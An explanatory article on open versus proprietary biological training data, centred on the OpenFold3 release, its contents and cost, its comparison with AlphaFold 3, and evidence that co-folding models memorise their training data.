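# Open and proprietary biological datasets, and whether open releases such as OpenFold's can keep AI capability widely spread

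## What biological AI models learn from, and what makes a dataset open

Biological AI models learn from measurements of living things, such as the sequences of proteins, their shapes and how strongly drugs bind to them, and then predict results that nobody has measured yet. Public archives hold some of this data, and companies hold much more. After training a model, some developers release everything that went into it, while others only let people run it through a website. The contents and terms of a release determine how much of the developer's ability others gain.

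Most of the evidence on this question comes from work on predicting protein structures, where the AI laboratory Google DeepMind led with its AlphaFold models.

### Proteins, ligands and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Biologists give each kind a letter, so they can write any protein as a string of letters called its sequence. In the cell, the chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do.

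Much of what proteins do involves binding to other molecules, called ligands. Chemists design many drugs to be ligands. The cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, bonds to a mutant form of the protein KRAS at the amino acid that the mutation introduced. To improve on such a drug, chemists need to know its pose, which is its position in the protein's pocket. They also need to know how tightly it binds, which they measure in a separate experiment called a binding assay.

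To see a pose, scientists usually grow a crystal of the protein with the ligand inside and pass X-rays through it, or freeze the pair and image it with an electron microscope. This can take days or years, depending on the protein. The main public archive for the results is the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which began with seven structures in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, according to *PDB History*, a page by the archive's American operator, RCSB PDB. Chithari, Young and colleagues (2026) report in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* that the archive now holds more than 260,000 structures and that 2025 was the first year with over 20,000 new deposits. *RCSB protein data Bank*, a paper on the archive's search tools, explains that the data are released under CC0, the most permissive Creative Commons licence, so anyone, including companies, may use them for any purpose without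 asking.

Most scientific journals will not publish a new structure until the researchers who solved it have deposited it in the archive. This rule built the archive, but it doesn't cover structures that drug companies solve for their own use and never publish, so the archive has gaps.

### What goes into a co-folding model

A co-folding model takes a protein's sequence and a chemical description of the molecules around it, and predicts the 3D structure they form together. The best known is AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Chai Discovery says its co-folding model, Chai-1, can handle small molecules, DNA and RNA as well as proteins.

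To train a model, the developer gives it a sequence with a known structure, compares its prediction with the measured positions of the atoms, and adjusts the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer tests the model on a held-out set of examples that were not used in training. Structures and sequences are the basic inputs, but developers also rely heavily on two other kinds of data.

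The first is the multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table that lines up a protein with its evolutionary relatives, one protein to a row, so that matching positions share a column. *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) shows five rows of one. All five proteins have the amino acids P and D in the same two adjacent columns; in the next column, two have W and three have M. A position that has stayed the same through evolution probably matters to the protein. Columns that change together are even more informative, because they suggest that the two amino acids touch in the folded protein, so that a change in one required a change in the other. Structure predictors rely heavily on this signal. AlphaFold2, the 2020 model that reached near-experimental accuracy for most proteins, is least accurate for those with few known relatives.

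Developers also train on distillation sets, which consist of another model's predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines distillation as a student model's imitation of a more powerful teacher. In structure prediction, however, the teacher is often no stronger than the student, and its predictions are used to add training examples for proteins that have no experimental structure. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) describe rebuilding AlphaFold2 from scratch with about 132,000 distinct experimental structures and about 270,000 predicted ones, so two thirds of the proteins in the training set had predicted structures. They excluded the parts of those predictions in which the teacher had low confidence.

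### Experimental and derived data

The crystal structure of KRAS bound to sotorasib is experimental data, because researchers measured it. A structure in the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* is derived data, because AlphaFold computed it from a sequence. The database, a joint project of Google DeepMind and the European public institute EMBL-EBI, offers over 260 million predictions, about a thousand for every structure in the PDB. It doesn't necessarily hold a thousand times the information, because the models that made the predictions learned from the PDB, and more predictions cannot make up for sparse measurements there.

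A single file can contain both measured and computed data. The sequences in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA) are measurements from sequencing machines, but aligning them is a computation that anyone with the same databases could repeat.

The raw sequences and structures were already public under open licences, but a single high-quality alignment can take several hours to compute. The more than 16 million alignments in OpenProteinSet, the collection that Ahdritz and colleagues released, took over four million hours. DeepMind had used such public sources to make its own alignments for AlphaFold2 but had not released them. Ahdritz and colleagues judged that the computation needed to repeat the work shut out "all but a few large research groups". OpenProteinSet removed that barrier, even though it contained only derived data and no new measurements.

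OpenProteinSet added no information about proteins that the public databases did not already contain. Derived data like this saves others computation that a rival with enough money could do itself, whereas experimental data adds information that a rival would have to run experiments to get. Derived data can still improve a model, since a good distillation set makes it more accurate by getting more out of the same measurements. But derived data goes out of date in a way that a good crystal structure does not. Most of the alignments in OpenProteinSet date from early 2022, and the sequence databases have grown since.

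Ahdritz and colleagues used DeepMind's AlphaFold2 weights for the teacher model that produced their 270,000 predicted structures, because training a separate teacher would have cost too much. Doing the same with AlphaFold 3 would violate its terms of use, which forbid using its output to train similar models.

### The parts of a release and the terms on them

"Open" can refer to any of several parts of a model. Anyone with the weights and the inference code, which runs the finished model, can make predictions. The training code is the software that produced the weights. The processed training data is the data in the form used for training, and it is prepared from raw data, such as the original PDB entries and sequence databases.

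Processing raw data takes more judgement than it may seem to. The training data for OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3, became public in March 2026. OpenFold's documentation describes discarding very blurry structures, applying cut-off dates, grouping protein chains that share 40% of their sequence so that much-studied families do not dominate, and matching each chain to its alignment. Two teams could start from the same public archive, make these choices differently and end up with different models. MIT CSAIL's *Boltz-1 Training Data*, the files behind a co-folding model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), accordingly includes both raw and processed alignments, along with a cleaned-up copy of the PDB.

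*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes completeness, which is how many of a model's parts the developer has released, from openness, which is whether the licences on those parts let people use, change and share them freely. The word "open" tends to merge the two. The framework lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. The lowest, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights and some documentation. Open Tooling adds the training and inference code, and Open Science adds the datasets and the code that processed them. A restrictive licence on any required part disqualifies the release. The paper cites a count of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in which about 65% of models and 72% of datasets had no licence.

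A model's code and weights can come under different terms. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025), a survey of medical models, records the weights licence wherever it differs from the code licence, on the ground that the weights licence governs reuse. For biological models the terms fall roughly into three kinds. Boltz-1 and Chai-1 come under standard software licences that permit commercial use. AlphaFold 3's source code carries a non-commercial licence. Its weights are available only by application. Under Google DeepMind's request form, Google grants access at its sole discretion to universities, non-profit bodies and similar organisations. Recipients may not pass the weights outside their organisation or use them in research on a company's behalf, and every copy carries an identifier that links it to the applicant. A drug company can therefore read how AlphaFold 3 works and inspect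 its code, but may not run it on a drug project.

A label such as "open source" is not a reliable way to tell which parts of a model have been released. Chai Discovery released Chai-1's weights and inference code under a permissive licence, which many people would call open source. But the MIT Jameel Clinic, which also had training code and data in mind, described Chai-1 as "closed-sourced but publicly available" when it announced Boltz-1, which came with both.

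### A hard case: free weights, private data

Profluent, a protein-design company in California, released the Profluent-E1 family of protein language models in November 2025. The models learn from sequences alone, by guessing masked amino acids, and can be used to predict which mutations will damage a protein. Anyone can download the weights for research or commercial work (Profluent, 2025), but the release did not include the Protein Atlas, the company's collection that supplied most of the training data. The Atlas contains 3.4 billion full-length proteins, according to Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3*.

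In *E1*, Jain, Beazer and colleagues report training their model on four trillion tokens, each roughly one amino acid. The first 1.5 trillion came from the Atlas alone, and the rest came from the Atlas and UniRef, a public sequence database, mixed in a 60:40 ratio. Depending on which source had the larger share, the Atlas supplied either 2.5 or 3 trillion tokens, about 62% or 75% of the total. The computing was modest compared with the data. The largest E1 model needed 64 high-end chips for 25 days, which a well-funded university group could rent.

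*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) sets the strictest current standard. It reserves "fully open source AI" for systems released with everything needed for independent reproduction, including training data, and gives Boltz-1 as an example. E1 does not meet this standard and belongs with the "open weights" models on the paper's scale.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, is more lenient about data. Its definition for AI requires the weights, the full training code and "data information", a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself may stay private if the developer cannot share it. The Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to objections, defends this exception with the example of medical AI, where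 privacy law forbids hospitals to publish patient records. It argues that requiring all data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. E1 still fits the exception badly, because protein sequences raise little of the privacy problem that patient records do, and commercial advantage, presumably Profluent's reason for keeping the Atlas private, is not among the Initiative's examples of why data might be unshareable. A developer also cannot avoid the requirement by calling only the weights open, because the Initiative applies the same test to "Open Source weights" as to a whole system.

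The Initiative's argument is weaker for co-folding models than for medical ones. The PDB is effectively unrestricted, so developers can train some very good models entirely on open data, as Boltz-1 showed. E1 is accurately described as an "open weights" model. Open weights are still quite useful to a laboratory that wants to use the model, but much less useful to one that wants to train a better one.

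### Use, adapt, build

Concentration of capability means that few organisations can build or use frontier biological models. A frontier model here is one that performs at or near the best measured level on a biological task. This is narrower than "frontier AI" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which means the most capable general-purpose systems.

"Build or use" covers three abilities that can spread at very different speeds. Using a model requires permission and either the weights and inference code or access to a website that runs it. Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller or more specialised dataset. This requires the weights, working training code and some data of one's own. Building the next model also requires the training data, along with far more computing and expertise.

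| Model | Who can use it | Who can adapt it | Can outsiders rebuild it from the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Non-commercial bodies that Google approves | Few: the public code only runs the model | No |
| Chai-1 | Anyone | Those able to write their own training code | No |
| Profluent-E1 | Anyone who accepts the licence | Anyone with suitable data and some skill | No, without the Protein Atlas |
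| Boltz-1 | Anyone | Anyone with suitable data and some skill | Yes, with enough computing |

AlphaFold2 was widely used, but only about one group could produce its successor. DeepMind made the model public, and researchers everywhere ran it, sped it up and built it into their own tools, but they lacked the training code and the alignments. DeepMind itself then retrained AlphaFold2 on complexes of several proteins, which produced the best predictor of such complexes. In the OpenFold paper, Ahdritz and colleagues describe this capability as having been, until recently, "exclusive to DeepMind".

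Of the three, the ability to build matters most over time, because people who can only use a model depend on whatever terms come with the next one. AlphaFold2 users faced this problem when AlphaFold 3 was released with a ban on commercial use. But data alone helps least with building. Training OpenFold took about 50,000 GPU hours, and a group training a similar model would still have to pay for the computing even if every file were public. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 1,500 hours, however, so a small group can test a new idea cheaply even if it cannot afford to train the finished model.

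## What the OpenFold release contains and what it lets others do

### From AlphaFold2 to OpenFold3

Mohammed AlQuraishi, now a professor at Columbia University, started OpenFold in 2021 with Nazim Bouatta and Gustaf Ahdritz to rebuild the parts of AlphaFold2 that DeepMind had not released. After the first AlphaFold won the field's main prediction contest in 2018, he had asked whether the best research would move to industrial labs, "with mere breadcrumbs left for academic groups", according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. In June 2022 the project released its own model, along with alignments for the first 400,000 proteins in OpenProteinSet. The same day, it announced that drug companies would help fund its work in exchange for a say in its direction.

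With the training data, researchers could run experiments that the weights alone would not have allowed. Ahdritz and colleagues retrained OpenFold many times on reduced training sets to see how much its accuracy depended on the size and variety of the data. A version trained on only 1,000 protein chains, less than 1% of the usual set, still scored slightly above the first AlphaFold's median result in the 2018 contest. Meta also reused parts of OpenFold in its own structure predictor, ESMFold.

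AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024 under tighter terms than its predecessor. At first outsiders could use it only through a website with a daily limit, while Isomorphic Labs had full access and the commercial rights. More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter criticising the journal *Nature* for publishing the paper without more detail about the model. DeepMind raised the limit to 20 predictions a day and promised to release the weights for academic use. That November, *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* (Callaway, 2024) reported that academics could download the code. According to Understanding AI, the terms on the weights forbid fine-tuning and distillation. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientists' access against its parent's wish to pursue drug discovery through Isomorphic.

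Other groups copied AlphaFold 3 faster than OpenFold did. Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix, a model from TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, all appeared in 2024. OpenFold3 followed as a preview in October 2025, with code and weights. The project skipped the name OpenFold2 to match DeepMind's numbering. In March 2026, the OpenFold Consortium released a second preview with better weights and, for the first time, the training data.

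The OpenFold Consortium is a nonprofit group of companies and academic labs. Its October announcement credits three lead groups: AlQuraishi's lab, Martin Steinegger's lab at Seoul National University, and a biodefence programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Corporate members include Novo Nordisk, Bayer and the AI company SandboxAQ. They get early access to the models and a vote on research priorities, but the finished model goes to everyone.

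### Inside the release

| Part | Contents | Where it came from | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures | PDB entries, cleaned and reformatted | Public measurements | CC BY 4.0 |
| Alignments | MSAs for the experimental and predicted structures | Computed from public sequence databases | CC BY 4.0 |
| Protein distillation set | About 13 million predicted structures | Computed with AlphaFold2's weights | CC BY 4.0 |
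| RNA distillation set | About 125,000 predicted structures | Computed with the first OpenFold3 preview | CC BY 4.0 |
| Code | Data preparation, training, inference and evaluation | Written by the OpenFold team | Apache 2.0 |
| Weights | About 368 million learned numbers | Trained on the data above | Apache 2.0 |

The two licences, CC BY 4.0 and Apache 2.0, both permit commercial use. CC BY 4.0 requires users to credit the source, and Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence. Anyone can download the OpenFold Consortium's *OpenFold3 Training Data* through Amazon's registry of open datasets without opening an account. The registry entry lists the update frequency as "Never".

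The dataset therefore won't keep up with the PDB, and its experimental structures were already old at release. According to NVIDIA's *Model Overview* (2025), which documents the first preview, every experimental structure in the training set entered the PDB before 30 September 2021. OpenFold chose that date to match AlphaFold 3, which makes comparisons between the two fairer.

Counts of the experimental structures vary. Dryden and Van Essen (2025) put the number at about 200,000 in the Livermore slides *ElMerFold*, while the consortium says more than 300,000 and NVIDIA about 400,000. The whole PDB has a little over 260,000 entries today, so the larger figures probably count something other than entries, perhaps the separate assemblies that one entry can contain.

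The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* describes how the team made the protein distillation set. The team grouped similar sequences from MGnify, a public database of sequences from whole microbial communities, and took one representative from each group with at least three members. For about 5 million of these, it built alignments with the slow, thorough search tools that AlphaFold 3 also uses. It used a faster method for another 10 million, then removed about 2 million whose alignments contained too few distinct relatives to be informative, leaving 13 million in all. The team predicted each structure both with and without templates, which are known structures of related proteins that the model can use as input, and kept the prediction with the higher model confidence.

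The teacher model used AlphaFold2's weights, as it did for the first OpenFold. AlphaFold 3's terms bar developers from using it as a teacher for the next open model, but they could use OpenFold3 instead. The team has already used OpenFold3 this way on a small scale for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into shapes.

### From a PDB entry to a training example

Most of the work in preparing the data is making a very mixed archive uniform. OpenFold's documentation describes the steps, and the crystal structure of KRAS bound to sotorasib is a useful example entry.

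The entry is a text file of atoms and coordinates. A script first reconstructs the full assembly, because crystallographers often list only one copy of a repeating unit. It then works out which atoms are bonded and labels each chain as protein, nucleic acid or ligand. Next, it deletes water, hydrogen atoms and any chain that collides with another, and adds entries for protein atoms that the experiment failed to locate. For sotorasib, chemistry software generates a plausible 3D shape from the drug's bonds alone, which gives the model realistic bond lengths without revealing the drug's pose in the protein.

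The pipeline then builds an alignment by searching several sequence databases for relatives of the KRAS protein. This search is the slowest step, and it runs once for each distinct sequence, so all entries with the same form of KRAS share one alignment.

The pipeline then filters the structures, with a very loose limit on blurriness that drops only those with a resolution worse than 9 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom). It clusters similar protein chains and also the interfaces where two chains meet. Ligands share a cluster only if they are chemically identical. A separate validation set, used to check progress during training, has a stricter limit of 4.5 ångströms and extra filters for resemblance to the training data.

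The model rarely trains on a whole large structure at once. In OpenFold's example settings, it uses crops of 384 tokens, where a token is roughly an amino acid or a ligand atom. One crop in five is a continuous stretch of chain. The rest are groups of tokens that are close together in space, and half of those centre on an interface, where a ligand such as sotorasib would sit. The model is given the sequence, alignment, templates and ligand for the crop and predicts the coordinates. NVIDIA puts the total used to train the first preview at about 20 million crops.

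An outside group can skip nearly all of these steps by downloading the processed PDB set with a single command. Groups with their own structures have more to do. According to the documentation, residue numbers in custom files must leave the right gaps for missing amino acids. OpenFold's project page still lists workflows for training on data from outside the PDB as "upcoming".

### Thirteen million structures or forty million

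Published accounts disagree on the size of the synthetic part of the dataset. The consortium, NVIDIA and the technical report give about 13 million. SandboxAQ's product page, *OpenFold3*, gives 40 million, and *OpenFold3 debuts as Apache-licensed protein co-folding model* (Buntz, 2025) gives more than 40 million.

The larger number almost certainly comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The lab's *Record-Breaking Protein-Folding Workflow* (2025) describes predictions for more than 41 million proteins, made on El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Dryden and Van Essen's slides of June 2025 list these predictions as OpenFold3's main distillation set. But the technical report on the second preview starts from about 15 million sequences and does not mention the 41 million.

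OpenFold probably released 13 million rather than Livermore's 41 million because it was following AlphaFold 3's recipe. Its project page describes the released set as a reproduction of the 13-million-sequence set in DeepMind's paper, so it had no need for more. On this reading, Livermore computed 41 million and the model trained on 13 million. People who download the data should expect the smaller number. The two predictions per protein do not explain the difference, since doubling 13 million gives only 26 million. The released set is also unlikely to be simply the best third of Livermore's, because Livermore's workflow used alignments from the slow search tools, while most of the released proteins have alignments from the faster one.

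### What it cost and what a newcomer would still pay

Mallory Tollefson, OpenFold's business development manager, told Understanding AI that the project had probably used "approximately $17 million of compute", all of it donated. AlQuraishi estimated that about $15 million of this was spent making the dataset. These are rough figures from people inside the project, but they can be checked against the amount of computing involved.

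SandboxAQ reports 40 million CPU hours for generating data and 5 million GPU hours "beyond model training", presumably excluding the training itself. CPUs are ordinary processors, which do most of the alignment searches, and GPUs are the chips that run the models. At plausible bulk prices of 4 cents per CPU hour and $2.50 per GPU hour, the data would have cost $1.6 million plus $12.5 million, or about $14 million. That is close to AlQuraishi's estimate, so the three figures are at least consistent.

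Understanding AI points out that $17 million split 37 ways is cheaper than a licence from a commercial supplier. That would be about $460,000 each. The split is notional, though, because much of the computing came from a government laboratory, on machine time that a university could not simply have bought. According to LLNL, the work ran during El Capitan's "shakeout" phase, when engineers were looking for faults, before the machine moved to national security work.

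Recreating the data today would probably cost much less than $15 million. Dryden and Van Essen report that their Livermore team made the prediction step 17 times faster, reaching about 2,400 structures a second on 43,200 processors. At that rate, two predictions for each of 13 million proteins would take about three hours, or 130,000 processor-hours, which would cost around $325,000 at $2.50 an hour. The alignments would cost more, up to $1.6 million if they account for all of the CPU hours. Few groups could match Livermore's efficiency, so the release saves a newcomer between about $2 million and $15 million.

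The release doesn't cover the cost of training. In *How Novo Nordisk, Columbia University and AWS collaborated to create OpenFold3*, Granata, Moos and colleagues describe using up to 256 GPUs around the clock for "a couple of weeks". Two weeks on 256 GPUs would be about 86,000 GPU hours, or roughly $215,000 at the same assumed price, which is 1.7 times what the first OpenFold needed. A group training its own model also needs fast networking and storage on the scale of a petabyte (a million gigabytes). Granata and colleagues cut their bill by 85% against Amazon's standard prices, partly by renting spare machines that Amazon could take back at two minutes' notice.

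Developing a model can also take far more computing than a single training run. Before the work began, Livermore estimated that training would take all of El Capitan three days, including the trial runs needed to choose good settings. That is 3.2 million processor-hours, nearly 40 times the final run. The estimate was a forecast for a different kind of chip, but it suggests how much of the computing can go to experiments before the final run. A newcomer can avoid most of this by copying OpenFold's settings, but not if they want to try a different design.

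Training OpenFold3 also takes skill. AlQuraishi called it "finicky" to train, because improving its predictions for one type of molecule can make another type worse. The first preview had several bugs. One gave the model faulty information about which chains a template belonged to, and another made the number of atoms used to judge its confidence depend on how good the prediction was. The OpenFold3 Team fixed both in the second preview. It also found that one of its software libraries had produced chemically poor RNA structures, which had already been used in training. The public files contain a corrected set, so a group that retrains the model will use slightly better RNA data than the published weights were trained on, and should not expect to get exactly the same model.

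### How OpenFold3 compares with AlphaFold 3

The OpenFold3 Team tested the second preview against AlphaFold 3 and several open models on structures newer than AlphaFold 3's training data. An academic collaborator ran AlphaFold 3 for them, presumably because AlphaFold 3's terms bar a consortium with corporate members from running it. The team counted only targets for which every model produced a prediction, and published its test code so that others could check the results.

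| Type of molecule | OpenFold3 (second preview) against AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Level or slightly ahead |
| Single RNA or DNA molecules | Slightly behind |
| Protein with RNA | Level or slightly ahead |
| Protein with DNA | Slightly behind |
| Protein with protein | Slightly behind |
| Protein with ligand | Behind overall |
| Antibody with its target | Behind, even after many attempts |

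Most of the differences in the first five rows are within statistical noise. AlphaFold 3 has a real lead on ligands and antibodies, which both matter a great deal in drug development.

For ligands, the team used Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that sorts protein-ligand complexes by how closely they resemble the training data. A co-folding model gives a slightly different answer each time it runs, so the team generated 25 structures per complex and selected the one with the model's highest confidence score. It also looked at the best of the 25, which only somebody who knew the right answer could identify. OpenFold3 was closer to AlphaFold 3 on this second measure, because it often produces a good pose but ranks a worse one higher. Better ranking might therefore close part of the gap without any new structures.

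Antibodies are immune proteins that bind to a particular target, called an antigen, and many modern drugs are antibodies. AlphaFold 3 gets noticeably better at predicting the structure of an antibody bound to its antigen if it makes hundreds of attempts and chooses among them. *OpenFold3 and The Future of Protein Folding*, a review of the first preview by consortium member Tamarind Bio, found this benefit in neither OpenFold3 nor its open rivals. The second preview does improve with more attempts, but more slowly than AlphaFold 3, and it was still behind after 1,000. The consortium has made antibodies a priority for 2026 and plans to expand the training data for them.

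OpenFold's performance on RNA is harder to judge. Its project page says the first preview was the only open model to match AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules, whereas the second was slightly behind AlphaFold 3 on a different benchmark. Tamarind Bio traced the early success to a small choice in data preparation, which was not to count ions and small ligands towards the limit of 20 chains per training crop. The crops could therefore include more of the surrounding RNA. If that is right, the choice took almost no extra work, and rivals can now copy it from the public code.

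OpenFold's supporters have sometimes described the results too generously. SandboxAQ says on its page that the model matches AlphaFold 3. Robin Röhm, chief executive of Apheris, a company that sells software for running OpenFold3, told Buntz in October 2025 that it was on a par with AlphaFold 3 for ligands and "significantly outperforming" Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. But in the OpenFold team's own tests, a later and better version of OpenFold3 still trailed AlphaFold 3 and was about level with Boltz-2, although Boltz-2 had the advantage of training on newer structures. The team also found that Protenix-v1, ByteDance's latest version at the time, was generally as good as OpenFold3 or better.

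OpenFold3 was not the best open co-folding model when its training data came out. The OpenFold3 paper claims more narrowly that the model is the only reproduction near AlphaFold 3's level that others can functionally reproduce and train from scratch. That may do more to spread the ability to build models than a small lead on a benchmark would.

### What others have done with it

OpenFold3 is now fairly easy to run. *Running AlphaFold3 and OpenFold3 protein-ligand structure prediction on SDSC Expanse* (Zonca, 2026) describes using one GPU node of an academic supercomputer in San Diego to predict how ligands bind the protein MCL1. The work was partly meant as a realistic teaching exercise. Companies can also run the model through NVIDIA's packaged version or Tamarind Bio's website.

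Several organisations have set out to adapt OpenFold3. In January 2026 SandboxAQ (2026) launched AQAffinity, which builds on the model to predict how tightly a drug will bind when no experimental structure is available. Novo Nordisk and Bayer said in October 2025 that they would adapt OpenFold3 to their internal data, and OpenBind, a UK initiative, planned to fine-tune it on new measurements. Five other drug companies were already jointly training it on their private structures.

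These projects show that others value the weights and the permission to change them, but they are weaker evidence that others value the training data. AQAffinity came out two months before the data did, and SandboxAQ had helped to build OpenFold3. NVIDIA, Novo Nordisk, Bayer and Tamarind Bio also had ties to the project. A better test will be whether groups with no connection to OpenFold train new models from the March 2026 files. By December, those files had been public for only about nine months, and a serious attempt takes money and time.

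The data can be useful without a full retraining. Protein researchers can use the alignments for other kinds of model, as they already could with OpenProteinSet. A group that doubts one of OpenFold's results can check whether a test protein, or something very like it, was in the training set. With AlphaFold 3, outsiders have to infer this from the paper. Stephanie Wankowicz, a structural biologist at Vanderbilt University who helped write the petition over AlphaFold 3, said in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that AlphaFold2 turned out to rely on structures it had memorized. She thought that looking inside AlphaFold 3 might reveal something similar for proteins and drugs.

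### No company's measurements

Every experimental structure in the release was already in the PDB. The sequences used for the alignments and the predicted structures came from public databases, and AlphaFold2's weights were also public. The OpenFold Consortium says that its members and industry partners contributed "funding, computational resources, and scientific expertise". It does not list their own crystal structures among these contributions, and the released training data includes nothing from those structures.

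The release therefore saves others computation but gives them no new measurements. A drug company can download the same files as everyone else and then add its own structures.

The public data probably has few structures of the kind that drug companies collect. Röhm told Science News that only about 2% of the public structures used to train AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 include a molecule with druglike properties. His company makes money by helping drug firms train models on private data, so he has an interest in the public data seeming inadequate. If he is roughly right and the training set has about 200,000 entries, only around 4,000 show the kind of binding that drug designers most want to predict.

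## When extra data improves a biological model

A new structure helps a model most when it shows something the existing data does not cover. Many new PDB entries closely resemble earlier ones because scientists keep returning to the proteins that matter most in medicine. Druglike molecules are scarce in the archive, and scientists have usually solved each one in only a few different pockets, so a model has little data on how the same molecule behaves in other pockets.

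### Accuracy on unfamiliar complexes

Runs N' Poses, the benchmark on which OpenFold3 trailed AlphaFold 3, measures how much this matters. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues built it from protein-ligand complexes that the PDB released between 30 September 2021 and January 2025 (*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, 2026). AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 were not trained on structures released after the first of those dates. The team kept only good crystal structures and removed near-duplicates, which left 2,600 complexes. Of these, 171 still showed the same protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, each with a different molecule bound.

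The team gave all four models the same alignments and, as in OpenFold's test, scored the most confident of 25 attempts. A prediction succeeded if the ligand was within about 2 ångströms of its true position and its distances to the surrounding protein atoms were also right.

For every test complex, the team then searched the older part of the PDB for the closest match. The match's similarity score is the share of the pocket that lines up with the older pocket, multiplied by how far the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. If 80% of the pocket lines up and the ligands overlap by 50%, the score is 40 out of 100. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a ready-made version of the benchmark, sorts 2,073 of the complexes into eight bins by this score.

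| Similarity to the closest training example | Test complexes | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 76 | 4% |
| 20–30 | 106 | 5% |
| 30–40 | 149 | 7% |
| 40–50 | 272 | 13% |
| 50–60 | 301 | 15% |
| 60–70 | 364 | 18% |
| 70–80 | 328 | 16% |
| 80–100 | 477 | 23% |

All four models did worse as similarity fell. Apheris' *Why co-folding models are here to stay* describes the drop as almost linear, down to about 20% success in the lowest-similarity bin. Apheris has a commercial interest in this result, but Škrinjar and colleagues also report a clear and fairly steady decline. The lowest-similarity bin has only 76 complexes, so the 20% could be off by about nine percentage points either way.

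A model's average score on the benchmark is a poor measure of how it handles unfamiliar complexes, because about 70% of the test complexes have a similarity to the training data above 50. Raising a model's success rate in the lowest similarity bin from 20% to 60% would raise its average by only 1.5 points. Pearl, a newer commercial model, scored 85.2% overall against AlphaFold 3's 74.4%, according to *Pearl* (2025). But Walters, in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, looked at the results by similarity and found that Pearl and the first OpenFold3 preview both struggled with complexes unlike their training data. Some developers now report the lowest bin separately, as in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026).

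### Memory or physics

The unfamiliar complexes are not physically harder to predict than the familiar ones. Škrinjar and colleagues tested this with conventional docking software, which places a ligand by estimating physical forces. They gave the software the correct shape of each protein, and it did about equally well on both groups.

The models' errors usually came from ligands sitting in familiar pockets in new ways, not from unfamiliar proteins. Even in the 30–40 bin, the average test protein shared more than 60% of its sequence and 80% of its pocket with the closest training example, and the models mostly got the pocket right.

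The team also tested a simple copying method, which took the closest training complex, laid the new ligand over the old one and moved atoms apart where they clashed. On familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3. However, the team used the true answer to find the closest match, which a real user could not do. Still, copying also did well in a blind contest on antiviral targets. A simple method based on known ligand poses reached around 70% success, while several co-folding entries exceeded 80%, according to *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility*.

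Another way to test for memorisation is to change a protein so that the ligand should no longer bind. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, did this with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP in three ways:

- with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP in place;
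- with phenylalanine, a bulky one that fills the pocket;
- with amino acids as unlike the originals as possible in size and polarity.

Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and an academic model, RoseTTAFold All-Atom. The models mostly kept the ATP in or near its original pocket, sometimes with physically impossible overlaps between atoms. Because CDK2 had been in the models' training data, the researchers repeated the test on MEK1, using a structure that had not been in that data. Three of the four models again barely moved the ligand, and the fourth had not placed it correctly to begin with. The researchers then made the same changes to 285 complexes and tested AlphaFold 3 on them. For each type of change, more than half of the poses it had originally predicted correctly stayed in place.

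Masters and colleagues also ran physics simulations to check that the ATP should leave. In the simulations, ATP spent 61% of the time bound to normal CDK2, 42% after the glycine change and none after the other two. The glycine result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could reasonably leave the ATP in place, but the other two changes exposed real errors.

The models do respond to some changes. Masters and colleagues added more and more methyl groups to a glucose molecule, which should stop it binding. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the molecule out of the pocket, while Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) sampled the range of poses a model can produce for three Runs N' Poses complexes. It found that the model could produce a pose further from the training data but favoured poses closer to it.

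More structures of the usual kind might not fix the errors on altered proteins. Changing 11 amino acids hardly affects the search for a protein's evolutionary relatives, so the model still receives an alignment that describes the normal protein. Masters and colleagues found no link between the number of training examples for a complex and how well the model responded to the changes. The PDB also contains very little information about molecules that fail to bind, because they form no complex whose structure could be determined. Drug companies have records of many such molecules, which could add information that thousands more crystal structures would not.

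### A worked example

In many areas of machine learning, error falls along a predictable curve as the training set grows:

error = a·N^(−b) + c

N is the number of training examples. The constant a sets the starting error, and b sets how quickly the error falls. The floor, c, is the error that remains however much data of the same kind the developer adds, perhaps because the measurements are noisy or the model's design cannot use them. Since N is raised to a negative power, each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error above the floor, so each equal reduction in error takes more data than the last.

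The curve assumes that new examples are as varied as the old ones. If many are near-duplicates, N is better defined as the number of distinct examples.

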